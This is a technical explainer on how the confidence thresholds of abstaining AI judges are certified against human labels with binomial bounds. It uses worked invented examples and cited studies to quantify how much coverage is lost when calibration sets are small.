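# Coverage lost when abstaining AI judges are calibrated on few human labels

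## How an AI judge's confidence threshold is certified with human labels

An AI judge is a language model that compares or grades other models' outputs in place of a human annotator. Developers use AI judges because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, call high-quality annotation "increasingly a bottleneck", but they also point to judges that favor their own outputs. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, describe systematic gaps between model and human assessments.

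The size of the gap depends a good deal on the task. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether AI agents know when not to act, the judge only had to recognize that an agent had held back, and it disagreed with the majority of three annotators on 4 of 200 items. Picking the better of two chatbot replies is harder. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), GPT-4 matched the human label on about 78% of such pairs.

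In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a query and two answers and picks the better answer. It makes an error when its choice differs from the human majority label, which is the answer that most annotators of that pair preferred. If a dataset has only one annotation per pair, that annotation serves as the label.

### Confidence, coverage and error

An AI judge can give a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each preference, often the probability that the model assigns to its preferred label. Jung and colleagues instead use a method called Simulated Annotators, which prompts the judge several times, each time with a few example preferences from a different human annotator, and averages the resulting probabilities. With either score, the judge's verdict is kept if its confidence is at least λ, and otherwise the judge abstains. The user can leave an abstained item unjudged or escalate it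 to a stronger judge or a human. A cascade is a sequence of judges, usually ordered from cheap to strong, in which each judge receives the items that the earlier ones abstained on.

A threshold of λ = 0.9 would give 90% agreement with humans if the judge's confidence matched its chance of agreeing with them, but often it doesn't. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat-assistant replies, Jung and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.217 for GPT-4-turbo's label probabilities, meaning that confidence and actual agreement differed by about 22 percentage points on average. The threshold therefore has to come from comparing the judge's labels with human labels on a set of items called the calibration set. Jung and colleagues used 500 such items on two benchmarks and 392 on a third.

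Any threshold has a coverage, the share of all items on which the judge gives a verdict, and an accepted-set error, the share of those verdicts that disagree with the human label. Accepted-set error is also called selective risk or false discovery rate. An invented example with ten items, sorted by confidence, shows how coverage and error change together. Each row gives their values when the threshold λ equals that row's confidence.

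| Confidence | Judge agrees with human majority | Coverage | Accepted-set error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | yes | 10% | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| 0.96 | yes | 20% | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| 0.93 | yes | 30% | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| 0.91 | yes | 40% | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 0.88 | no | 50% | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.84 | yes | 60% | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 0.79 | yes | 70% | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| 0.71 | no | 80% | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 0.64 | yes | 90% | 2 of 9 (22%) |
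| 0.55 | no | 100% | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Suppose the user will tolerate 15% error. The lowest threshold in the table that meets this is 0.79, with one error in seven items. But with so few items, the observed rate alone can't guarantee that error on future items will stay within 15%. A judge whose true error rate above that threshold was 30% would still make at most one error in seven items about a third of the time.

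### What the certificate promises

The user sets two numbers. The target error, α, is the highest accepted-set error the user allows, so 1 − α is the target agreement. The failure probability, δ, is the allowed chance of certifying a threshold whose true error exceeds α because the judge, by chance, made unusually few errors on the calibration set.

With α = δ = 0.10, if many teams each drew their own calibration set from the same source and ran the same procedure, at least 90% of them would get a threshold whose true error on accepted items is at most 10%. A team whose procedure certifies no threshold, so that its judge always abstains, counts as a success. This calibration-conditional guarantee is stronger than one that keeps error within the target only on average over calibration sets. Experimenters check it by randomly splitting a labeled dataset many times, calibrating on one part and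 measuring agreement on the other. The guarantee success rate is the share of splits in which measured agreement reaches the target.

### Count, bound, stop

The certification itself is short.

1. Write down a list of thresholds from strict to loose, without consulting the calibration data.
2. At the current threshold λ, count the calibration items that the judge accepts, n, and the disagreements among them, k.
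3. From n and k, compute an upper confidence bound on the true accepted-set error at λ.
4. If the bound is at most α, the threshold passes; move to the next, looser one. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

The result is the certified threshold. Most of the work happens in step 3, which relies on the exact binomial bound, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. Consider a single λ that was on the list from the start. If the true error rate among accepted items is R, then k behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability R. The bound is the value b that solves

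P(Bin(n, b) ≤ k) = δ,

where Bin(n, b) stands for the number of errors in n independent verdicts, each wrong with probability b. In words, b is the highest error rate at which a count as low as k would still turn up with probability δ. Any higher rate makes the observed count too lucky to believe. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, stress that no tighter numerical bound exists in this setting, and that convenient formulas such as Hoeffding's inequality only approximate it and give up some slack.

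Equivalently, a threshold passes exactly when P(Bin(n, α) ≤ k) ≤ δ, that is, when a judge with an error rate of exactly α would make k or fewer errors in n verdicts with probability at most δ. Suppose α = δ = 0.10 and the judge made no errors. A judge that errs 10% of the time gets n verdicts right in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. For n = 21 this is 0.109, just above δ, so the threshold fails. For n = 22 it is 0.098, so the threshold passes. At these settings, then, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted calibration items to pass even if the judge gets them all right, and the ten items in the table could not have certified any threshold.

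The coin-toss model holds even though the judge picks which items to accept, because the choice depends only on the judge's confidence and never on the human label. Geifman and El-Yaniv argue this by fixing the number of accepted items, n. Given n, the accepted items are independent draws from the population of items that pass the threshold, so the bound is valid for each possible n and therefore overall.

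Jung and colleagues suggest starting the search at the largest λ, for instance 0.999. Followed literally, this would make the search fail at its first step whenever fewer than the minimum 22 calibration items have a confidence that high. In *Learn then Test* (2021), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues avoid this problem in an experiment on abstaining classifiers by dropping every threshold that accepts fewer than 25 calibration items. Strictly, this lets the calibration data influence the list of thresholds to test. A cleaner way is to choose the starting point from the judge's confidence scores on separate, unlabeled items.

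### Why testing in a fixed order is valid

The bound covers one threshold chosen in advance. The procedure tests many and lets the data decide where to stop, so the promise needs its own proof. It takes two lines:

*Let λ\* be the first threshold on the list whose true accepted-set error exceeds α. To return λ\* or any bad threshold after it, the search must first pass λ\*, and a fixed threshold with true error above α passes with probability at most δ.*

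If no threshold on the list is bad, the search cannot choose a bad one. The argument works because λ\* depends on the population and the list, which are both fixed before anyone draws a calibration set. Nobody needs to know which threshold λ\* is. Thresholds beyond λ\* add no risk, however many there are, because the search can reach them only by passing λ\* first.

The fixed order matters because if someone computed the bound at every threshold and then picked the loosest one that passed, each bad threshold could pass by luck, and the combined chance of this could exceed δ. This problem arises in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), which applies the same method to a judge that checks factual answers. With one threshold, the paper's rule requires every stricter threshold to pass as well, as fixed-order testing does. Another version sends uncertain items to a web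 search and a second verdict, which adds a second threshold. This version searches all pairs of thresholds and takes the pair with the highest coverage, but the paper's theorem covers any single fixed pair, not the search. To account for the search, the paper also reports a conservative variant that divides δ by the number of pairs.

The older solution is to divide δ among the tests. Statisticians had spent some 60 years studying classifiers that may decline to answer before Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to deep neural networks. They found the threshold by binary search, which takes about log₂(m) tests on m labeled items, and ran each test at δ divided by the number of tests. With 500 labels, that means nine tests, each with a failure probability of about 0.011 when δ is 0.10. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 1% while answering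 for more than 78% of the images, at δ = 0.001.

Angelopoulos and colleagues treated the choice of threshold as a multiple hypothesis testing problem, in which the hypothesis for each threshold is that its error is too high. This made it possible to use methods such as fixed sequence testing, which they credit to a 1991 article by Peter Bauer on clinical trials. Fixed sequence testing runs every test at the full δ. They also proved that the probability of a false certification equals the probability that λ\* passes, so little of δ goes unused, whereas dividing δ among the tests usually leaves the true failure rate well below δ.

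Jung and colleagues then applied the method to AI judges in a 2025 ICLR paper. Their written proof establishes the bound for one fixed λ and then substitutes the threshold chosen from the data, a step that the fixed-λ bound alone does not justify. The argument about λ\* fills this gap, so their guarantee for a single judge holds. Geifman and El-Yaniv calibrated on about 5,000 images for CIFAR-10, and Angelopoulos and colleagues on 5,000 for their abstaining classifier, but judges usually have a tenth as many calibration examples or fewer.

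### What happens when error does not fall with confidence

The proof does not assume that higher confidence means lower error. Readers may miss this partly because Jung and colleagues, when introducing fixed-order testing, remark that risk is nearly monotonic, meaning that it tends to rise as λ falls, and say that this "allows" the method. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, accordingly describe the guarantee as relying on monotonicity. They also show that monotonicity can fail. With GPT-4 as judge, on the data of Jung and colleagues and 500 further AlpacaEval examples, agreement with humans did not always rise from one confidence band to the next.

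The plots give reason for caution about the confidence scores, but they don't affect the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues state that any ordering gives valid error control as long as nobody uses the calibration data to choose it, and Geifman and El-Yaniv had also assumed nothing about the score. Even a random ordering would be valid, though the procedure would tend to stop early.

A poor ranking does harm mainly by making the search stop early. If the percentages in the table of ten items were the true error rates and α were 15%, the search would pass 0.91 and stop at 0.88, where the error is 20%. It would never reach 0.79, where the error is back down to 14%, so coverage would be 40% instead of the attainable 70%. Attainable coverage is the coverage at the loosest threshold whose true accepted-set error is at most α, which only someone with unlimited labels could know. Angelopoulos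 and colleagues partly address this problem by starting the search at several points on the list of thresholds, but each start then gets only a share of δ, which makes every individual test harder to pass.

### The same-distribution assumption

The guarantee requires calibration items and future items to be independent draws from the same distribution. Independence fails if, for example, the calibration set contains twenty comparisons that share one prompt. Their errors will tend to be correlated, so the twenty labels will carry less information than twenty independent labels would.

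It is harder to ensure that the calibration data match the data the judge will later be used on. Jung and colleagues note that people usually calibrate on outputs from known models and then use the judge on outputs from new ones. When they simulated this by calibrating and testing on separate groups of models, the target still held in more than 90% of splits, with a small loss of coverage. Badshah and colleagues are stricter and hold that any change of task, judge or evaluated model calls for recalibration.

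They also tested a milder change. Their judge reads web pages, which appear and disappear over time, so they repeated the searches for 2,000 questions on each of two benchmarks about three months later. The overlap between the old and new top-three result lists averaged only 0.30 on one benchmark and 0.24 on the other (1 would mean identical lists). Thresholds set using the old pages still kept the error on the new ones below every target tested. These results are averages over 100 random splits for one judge, so they don't show how often a single calibration set would have missed its target. They fit the theory, which requires the error rate among accepted items to stay the same but allows changes that don't affect it.

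A shift in the mix of items is more dangerous, because the certified error is an average over everything the judge accepts. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that all the errors may fall in one subgroup. Suppose a fifth of the accepted items are coding questions, and the judge errs on 40% of those and 2.5% of the rest. The overall error is 10%, so a certificate at α = 0.10 would be correct. If coding questions later make up two fifths of the accepted items, the error rises to 17.5%, even though the judge, the threshold and the difficulty of each kind of question are unchanged.

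## Why few labels make a judge abstain more than its accuracy requires

Even when the calibration items match future items, a certified judge usually abstains more than its errors require. With only a few hundred labels, the upper bound on its error, which must stay within the target error α, lies well above the error itself. The sample-size loss is the attainable coverage minus the certified coverage, which is the share of items on which the judge abstains only because there are too few labels to show that it could have given verdicts within α.

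An invented judge helps to put numbers on this. Suppose that when it keeps its most confident share c of all items, its accepted-set error is

R(c) = 0.02 + 0.12c.

At full coverage the judge's error is 14%, so it agrees with humans on 86% of items. On its most confident items, its error is slightly above 2%. If the error at coverage c is 0.02 + 0.12c, the attainable coverage for a target error of 10% is 67%. Real error curves are not straight lines, but a line keeps the arithmetic simple.

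### Abstention that more labels cannot remove

This judge has to abstain on a third of the items even with unlimited labels, and that third has two causes.

One is the number of errors. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the least abstention that any method can achieve. Let μ be the error rate at full coverage and p the share of items that the judge keeps. Within the target, the kept items contribute at most αp to the error rate. The abstained items contribute at most 1 − p, which happens if the judge would have got all of them wrong. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and therefore

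abstention = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

For the invented judge, the minimum abstention rate is 0.04/0.90, or 4.4%. Kotte notes that this minimum holds "regardless of bound tightness, score quality, or calibration size". It can be large. A model with an average error of 24% at recognizing names in text must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs to meet a 10% error target.

The other cause is the confidence score. Abstaining on 4.4% of cases would be enough only if the judge's least confident verdicts were all wrong. In practice, right and wrong verdicts mix at every confidence level, so the judge has to withhold many correct verdicts to avoid enough incorrect ones. For the invented judge, this accounts for the remaining 29 percentage points of abstention. A better confidence score could reduce that figure, but more calibration labels could not.

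When a judge fails to certify, a user can roughly check whether the judge is too inaccurate or the labels are too few by comparing the observed error with the target. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) makes this comparison for a model that silences false heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care, where the error to limit is the share of silenced alarms that were genuine. It calls a target model-limited if the observed error exceeds it, and sample-limited if the observed error meets the target but the upper bound on the error does not. Almost all the failures to certify were sample-limited. The same comparison works for an AI judge, though the observed error is itself unreliable when the judge has accepted few items.

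### Why a stricter threshold helps only up to a point

With α = δ = 0.10, a threshold passes the exact binomial bound with at most 2 errors among 52 accepted items, an observed error rate of 3.8%. The limit is 10 errors among 152 items (6.6%) and 22 among 300 (7.3%). These rates are below the 10% target by a safety margin of 6.2 points at 52 items, 3.4 at 152 and 2.7 at 300.

A judge that fails at one threshold can be tested at a stricter one, where its error is lower. But a stricter threshold also leaves fewer accepted items, and fewer items require a wider margin. The table shows this tradeoff for the invented judge with a calibration set of 500 labels. The last column gives the chance of passing the test at that threshold, ignoring all other tests.

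| Accepted items (of 500) | Errors allowed | Allowed error rate | Judge's true error | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 0% | 2.5% | 57% |
| 52 | 2 | 3.8% | 3.2% | 76% |
| 104 | 6 | 5.8% | 4.5% | 81% |
| 152 | 10 | 6.6% | 5.6% | 76% |
| 225 | 16 | 7.1% | 7.4% | 50% |
| 300 | 22 | 7.3% | 9.2% | 15% |
| 333 | 25 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 7% |

Reducing the number of accepted items from 300 to 152 is worthwhile because the true error falls by 3.6 points and the allowed rate by only 0.7. Reducing it from 52 to 22 is not, because the true error falls by only 0.7 points while the allowed rate falls by 3.8 points, to zero. The last row shows the attainable coverage. The threshold there is acceptable because the judge's error is exactly on target, but it passes only if the judge happens to make far fewer errors than usual on the calibration items.

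Without a margin, the loosest threshold whose observed error is at most α has a true error above α roughly half the time. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compared such thresholds with certified thresholds, which include a margin, for models that answer questions about medical images. With a tolerance of 20% error, thresholds without a margin exceeded the tolerance on test questions in 14 of 36 cases, compared with 1 of 20 for certified thresholds.

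### The loss at 200 to 5,000 labels

A normal approximation turns the margin into a formula. For m accepted items it is about 1.28 × √(α(1 − α)/m), where 1.28 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to δ = 0.10. At α = 0.10 this equals 1.28 × 0.3/√m. With n labels and coverage c, the judge accepts about nc calibration items. If the observed error equals the true error, the certified coverage is the largest c that solves

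0.02 + 0.12c + 1.28 × 0.3/√(nc) = 0.10.

The next table gives the solutions, rounded to whole percentage points, and the resulting workload for human reviewers, assuming they review every item the judge abstains on.

| Labels | Typical certified coverage | Sample-size loss | Human reviews per 10,000 items | Extra reviews due to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | none | 67 points | 10,000 | 6,700 |
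| 500 | 45% | 22 points | 5,500 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 53% | 14 points | 4,700 | 1,400 |
| 2,000 | 57% | 10 points | 4,300 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 61% | 6 points | 3,900 | 600 |
| Unlimited | 67% | 0 | 3,300 | 0 |

The 500-label row matches the usual size of Jung and colleagues' calibration set. With that many labels, the judge would decide 4,500 of 10,000 items and send the other 5,500 to people. Of those 5,500, about 400 are unavoidable given the number of errors the judge makes, 2,900 are due to its imperfect confidence score, and 2,200 are due to having only 500 labels.

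At 200 labels the equation has no solution, because the smallest value of its left side is 10.4%, just over the target. That minimum occurs at about 23% coverage. A typical run therefore certifies nothing, and the judge abstains on every item even though it agrees with people on 86% of them. The equation first has a solution at about 233 labels.

If a calibration label costs as much as a review, the first few hundred extra labels recover their cost quickly. Going from 500 to 1,000 labels saves 800 reviews per 10,000 items, so the 500 extra labels recover their cost after about 6,250 items. Going from 2,000 to 5,000 labels saves only 400 reviews per 10,000 items, so recovering the cost of the 3,000 extra labels takes 75,000 items.

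These figures are suitable for planning but not for certification. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on verifying chain-of-thought reasoning, notes that a bound based on the normal approximation is asymptotic and gives no guarantee at any finite sample size. The approximation also slightly understates the margin. At 52 accepted items it gives 5.3 points, while the exact bound needs 6.2. The difference matters less by 225 items, where the exact bound allows 16 errors and the invented judge makes 16.7 on average. The judge therefore has a roughly even chance of passing at 45% coverage, as it should if 45% is a typical value. A larger simplification is that the equation treats each threshold separately. A real search must also pass every earlier threshold on its list, so it stops sooner in some runs, and results vary considerably from one calibration set to another.

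### Flat error curves and slow improvement

The loss depends on how steeply the error rises with coverage near the target. To make room for the margin, the judge has to lower its true error by the same amount, and it can do so only by giving up coverage. On a straight error curve,

sample-size loss = margin / slope.

With 500 labels, the invented judge accepts about 227 calibration items at its certified threshold, which makes the margin 2.5 points. Its error rises by 0.12 points for each point of coverage, so it must give up about 8 points of coverage to lower its error by one point. Multiplying that by the margin gives a coverage loss of just over 21 points, which the table shows as 22 because of rounding.

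A second judge has error 0.06 + 0.06c. It is more accurate overall than the first, with 12% error instead of 14%, and its attainable coverage is also 67%. But its curve is half as steep, because its confidence is a weaker guide to which verdicts are right. Even its most confident verdicts are wrong 6% of the time. This judge needs four times as many labels for the same certified coverage. It typically has no certified coverage until it has about 930 labels, and it reaches 45% only at 2,000. So a user cannot predict from either a judge's overall accuracy or its attainable coverage how many labels it will need.

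How well a confidence score ranks answers overall doesn't determine how many it can certify. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about medical images. The score with the highest AUROC, which is the chance that a random correct answer gets more confidence than a random wrong one, reached 0.627 and certified 2.1% of answers at a 20% tolerance. Another score had an AUROC of 0.625 and certified 7.1%. They used more than 10,000 calibration questions, so a small sample was not the main problem. They attribute the difference to how cleanly a score separates correct from wrong answers among those it is most confident about, which AUROC does not capture because it averages over all answers.

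The loss in the table falls slowly because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of accepted items, so halving the margin takes four times as many. Going from 500 labels to 2,000 cuts the loss by slightly more than half, because the judge also accepts a larger share of the items. Cutting the loss to one point would take about 156,000 labels, more than almost anyone would collect to calibrate a judge.

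Stricter error targets require more labels and lower the attainable coverage. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026), which certifies thresholds for tasks such as content moderation, calculates that a 5% target at δ = 0.10 needs at least 45 accepted items without an error, compared with 22 for a 10% target. For the first invented judge, a 5% target lowers the attainable coverage to 25%. By the same normal approximation, it would typically take at least about 2,300 labels to certify any threshold for this judge.

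### A search that starts too strictly

The formula leaves out a further loss, which depends on how the user sets up the search. Suppose the search starts at the threshold that accepts 22 calibration items and then moves down one item at a time. The exact bound first allows one error at 38 items, so a single error among the 37 most confident items ends the search.

With 500 calibration labels, the invented judge is wrong on about 2.9% of those items, so the chance that it gets all 37 right is 0.971³⁷, or about a third. In 43% of runs, an error occurs among the first 22 items and the judge certifies nothing. In about another 23%, the first error comes between the 23rd and the 37th item, and the search stops with less than 8% coverage. The remaining runs can still stop early, since a second error before the 52nd item also ends the search. The same judge would pass a single test at 104 items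 four times out of five.

A long list of thresholds does not weaken the guarantee, but it can reduce coverage because each extra threshold ahead of the good ones is another chance for testing to stop before it reaches them.

Syed and Yasaei considered a search of this kind for their alarms and found that, at a 5% target, it would have stopped at the first step in 15 of 18 runs. The strictest threshold silenced no alarms, so the upper bound on its error was 100%. They write that the bound at such thresholds is wide "for want of data, not because risk is high".

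Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, had the same problem with verifiers, which score whether a model's written reasoning leads to a correct answer. The calibration sets had 67 to 158 problems. The strictest threshold on the list accepted nine of them, and nine correct answers cannot certify an error target below 23%, so a search from that end always failed at stricter targets. Balaji's standard method divides δ among up to 20 thresholds instead of testing them in a fixed order. In one set of tests, the target was about the model's overall error rate, so accepting every answer would have met it or come very close, yet average coverage was 21%. Most of that shortfall is sample-size loss, including the loss added by dividing δ.

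One possible remedy is to start the search at the first threshold that passes. This raised average coverage from 21% to 43% in Balaji's tests, but it has no proof of validity because the starting point then depends on the labels.

Fixing a better starting point before looking at the labels does work. Balaji set the thresholds using separate training data and started at a point where enough items would be above the threshold for a certificate to be possible. At a target of three-quarters of the model's overall error rate, dividing δ gave an average coverage of 5% and certified something in 10% of calibration draws. The better starting point raised these figures to 16% and 28%, but the verifier still accepted nothing in nearly three-quarters of draws.

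With 500 calibration labels, a threshold that keeps about 21% of unlabeled items will accept roughly 104 calibration items, the number at which the invented judge is most likely to pass. If the judge fails there, it certifies nothing, although a stricter starting threshold might have secured a few percent of coverage. Starting with a much looser threshold is worse because the true error gets too close to the target.

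Setting thresholds without the calibration data seems to reduce coverage only slightly. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues set thresholds using separate unlabeled scores instead of the calibration scores, certified coverage at the largest label budgets fell by at most 1.3 points for the confidence scores they had trained on medical data.

Some procedures instead set a minimum number of accepted items. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* removes every threshold that accepts fewer than 25 items, or fewer than the theoretical minimum if that is higher. Kotte uses 200 evenly spaced thresholds and requires at least 20 accepted items. At α = δ = 0.10, 20 would be slightly too few, since even the exact bound requires 22. Starting at that minimum is still a poor choice. The invented judge has a 57% chance of passing at 22 items and an 81% chance at 104.

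A coarse list of thresholds also helps, because it leaves fewer chances for testing to stop by bad luck. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022), which certifies when a language model can stop computing early, used steps of about 0.05 on the grounds that neighboring thresholds perform about equally well, so testing all of them gains little. But steps that are too large lose coverage. If the invented judge were tested only at 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% coverage, it would typically end at 40% instead of 45%.

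A user who doesn't know where to start the search can use the method Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed, which searches from several starting points. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on getting language models to decline questions they are unsure about, uses this method to depend less on strict thresholds when there are few items. Splitting δ across five starts, at 0.02 each, raises the minimum number of error-free items at a 10% target from 22 to 38.

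### Coverage measured at different calibration sizes

Badshah and colleagues measured how coverage changes as the calibration set shrinks. Their judge, the open model Qwen3-8B, checked answers to 2,000 questions from each of two benchmarks, TriviaQA and the harder HotpotQA, with a web search for uncertain cases. They calibrated on 10%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the items, using the exact binomial bound at δ = 0.05. The table gives the coverage for some of their targets.

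| Calibration labels | TriviaQA, α = 0.10 | TriviaQA, α = 0.15 | HotpotQA, α = 0.15 | HotpotQA, α = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 38% | 81% | 25% | 55% |
| 500 | 54% | 89% | 41% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 91% | 49% | 74% |
| 1,500 | 66% | 92% | 53% | 77% |

On TriviaQA at α = 0.10, the judge loses 25 points of coverage when the number of labels drops from 1,000 to 200. At α = 0.05, coverage on TriviaQA falls from 15% with 1,500 labels to 2% with 200, and coverage on HotpotQA rounds to zero at every label count. Badshah and colleagues describe coverage on TriviaQA as stable, which is fair only at α = 0.15 or above.

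The coverages for TriviaQA at α = 0.10 lie nearly on a straight line when plotted against 1/√(accepted items), as they should if the loss is proportional to that quantity. Extrapolating the line gives an attainable coverage of about 77%. By that estimate, the judge loses about 39 percentage points of coverage with 200 labels and 11 with 1,500. For HotpotQA at α = 0.20, the same method gives an attainable coverage of about 87%, with losses of 32 points with 200 labels and 10 with 1,500. These are rough extrapolations from four averages each.

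Having few labels may reduce coverage more than these figures suggest. They come from the uncorrected search over pairs of thresholds, which could benefit from lucky pairs and never had to stop at an unlucky one. With the correction for the number of pairs, coverage on HotpotQA at α = 0.20 and 1,000 labels fell from 74% to 30%. Badshah and colleagues consider that correction far too pessimistic because neighboring thresholds accept nearly the same items, and they expect the best valid result to be much closer to 74%. The labels also came from another language model with access to reference answers, and human labels for subjective comparisons might give a flatter error curve.

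They also varied δ, which tests the normal approximation. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 widens the margin from 1.64 to 2.33 standard deviations. The square of the ratio between these is about 2, so the stricter δ should reduce coverage about as much as halving the number of labels. With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.01, coverage was 53% on TriviaQA at α = 0.10 and 69% on HotpotQA at α = 0.20, compared with 54% and 70% with 500 labels and δ = 0.05.

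## How much the outcome varies from one label set to another

With 500 labels, the invented judge's certified coverage is typically 45%. But a team usually collects its labels only once, and the coverage certified from its own set may be higher or lower.

### What the guarantee promises to the owner of one label set

With δ = 0.10, up to one calibration set in ten may give a threshold whose true error exceeds the target. A team with such a set can't tell, because the error rate it observes is still below the target. Suppose the target is 10% and the search for the invented judge reached 75% coverage, where the true error is 11%. To pass, the judge must have made at most 29 errors on 375 accepted calibration items, or 7.7%. A team whose search stopped at 45% coverage, where the true error is well within the target, would have seen up to 16 errors on 225 items, or 7.1%. Distinguishing a true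 error of 11% from 10%, with a 10% risk of a mistake in each direction, would take about 6,000 fresh labels on accepted items.

Large breaches are rarer than small ones. The invented judge would pass the test at 75% coverage with only about 2% of label sets.

The limit of one false certificate in ten is a share of all calibration sets, including those that certify nothing, and not of the certificates issued. Take a judge that errs on 11% of items at every confidence level, so that no threshold meets a 10% target. If the search starts at 22 accepted items, the judge passes only if it makes no errors on them, which has probability 0.89²², or about 8%. This is within the limit, but every certificate issued for this judge is false. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the same caution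 about its own method for models that decline questions, noting that its 1 − δ is not "confidence conditional on passing".

An average guarantee limits only the error rate in the pooled verdicts of many teams, so some teams' strict thresholds can offset others' loose ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, warns that under such a guarantee, an unusual batch of calibration data can still lead to errors on nearly all future items. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes the guarantee as controlling the mean of the results across calibration sets but not their distribution.

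A guarantee for each individual item would be stronger than either. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) notes that no finite calibration set can provide one without assumptions about the data. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved a version of this for methods that output a set of possible labels. If an exact item never recurs, its true label could change without visibly affecting the calibration data. A method that is right 90% of the time on every such item, whatever the data, must therefore include each possible label at least 90% of the time. With two possible answers, it would include both at least 80% of the time, which for a judge amounts to abstaining. A particular verdict under a 10% certificate could therefore have a 1% or a 40% chance of being wrong.

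### How error varies with the calibration draw

Vovk also studied how much the error rate of conformal prediction differs between calibration sets. A conformal method outputs a set of labels for each item and makes an error if the set omits the true label. The calibration data determine how poorly a label may fit before the method drops it. His (ε, δ)-validity is a calibration-conditional guarantee with a target error of ε.

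His exact result uses the same binomial tail as the certificate. If a method aims for an average error of ε and has n calibration labels, the chance that its true error exceeds E is at most

P(Bin(n, E) ≤ ⌊ε(n + 1) − 1⌋),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With n = 500 and both rates at 10%, this is the probability of at most 49 errors in 500, about 48%. The chance equals this value when no two items have the same score. So a method that meets its target perfectly well on average can still exceed it on nearly half of all calibration sets. To bring that share down to 10%, the method has to aim for an average error of a little over 8%. Vovk's simpler formula, which relies on Hoeffding's inequality, requires a margin of 4.8 points and so an aim of about 5%. He calls it "somewhat crude".

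*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Vovk with showing that the share of correct prediction sets, given the calibration data, follows a Beta distribution. At a 10% target, the standard deviation of the error rate is 1.3 points with 500 labels and 0.9 with 1,000. The tutorial describes 1,000 labels as sufficient for most purposes, since the error rate then usually falls between 8% and 12%. Averaged over many label sets, the error rate is almost exactly on target, even when each set is small. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that this average is within 1/(n + 1) of the target, where n is the number of labels, or 0.2 points at 500 labels. An experiment that reports only the average error would therefore miss nearly all of the variation between label sets.

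Vovk calibrated a spam classifier on 999 real emails at a 5% error target and tested it on 1,000 others, repeating this with eight random seeds. The measured error ranged from 4.1% to 7.7% and exceeded 5% in six of the eight runs. He adds that other seeds usually gave fewer errors.

The Beta distribution does not apply to a judge that abstains, because the judge's accepted-set error depends only on the items it accepts, and the number of accepted items changes with the threshold.

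### Threshold, true error and coverage

The chosen threshold, its true error and its coverage all vary from one label set to the next. The threshold alone is hard to interpret, because lowering it from 0.90 to 0.88 may raise coverage by ten percentage points or not at all, depending on where the judge's confidence scores lie. Coverage is easy to measure on unlabeled items, but the true error stays unknown.

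For a given judge, the threshold determines both coverage and true error. A label set on which the judge happens to make few errors gives a looser threshold, with more coverage and usually more true error. The runs that breach the error limit are therefore among those with the highest coverage. A team that calibrated on five independent label sets and kept the threshold with the most coverage would tend to pick a breach if there was one. If each label set has up to a 10% chance of producing a breach, the chance of at least one among five can be as high as 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

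A short calculation gives a rough idea of the spread in coverage. At 45% coverage, the invented judge's true error is 7.4%, and its observed error on 225 items has a standard deviation of

√(0.074 × 0.926 / 225) ≈ 1.7 points.

The search stops roughly where the upper bound crosses 10%. In the normal approximation, the bound at coverage c is the error, 0.02 + 0.12c, plus a margin of 0.384/√(500c). At 45% coverage, each additional point of coverage raises the error by 0.12 points and shrinks the margin by about 0.03, so the bound rises by 0.09 points. If the observed error is 1.7 points higher than usual, the bound crosses 10% at a coverage about 19 points lower (1.7/0.09).

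The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about 12 points with 1,000 labels, 8 with 2,000 and 5 with 5,000. Each is slightly below the sample-size loss at the same number of labels, because the margin is 1.28 standard deviations of the same noise. The second invented judge, whose error curve is half as steep, still has a spread of about 20 points with 2,000 labels.

This approximation assumes that bad luck shifts the whole error curve by the same amount and that the bound's slope stays constant. But the bound flattens at lower coverage and stops falling at about 17%, so a very unlucky label set tends to leave no certified coverage, rather than slightly less.

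A short list of thresholds allows an exact calculation. Suppose the search tests the invented judge at thresholds that accept 104, 152, 225, 300 and 333 of 500 items, in that order, and stops at the first failure. The table shows where the search ends.

| Certified coverage | True error | Share of label sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19% |
| 21% | 4.5% | 11% |
| 30% | 5.6% | 25% |
| 45% | 7.4% | 31% |
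| 60% | 9.2% | 8% |
| 67% | 10.0% | 6% |

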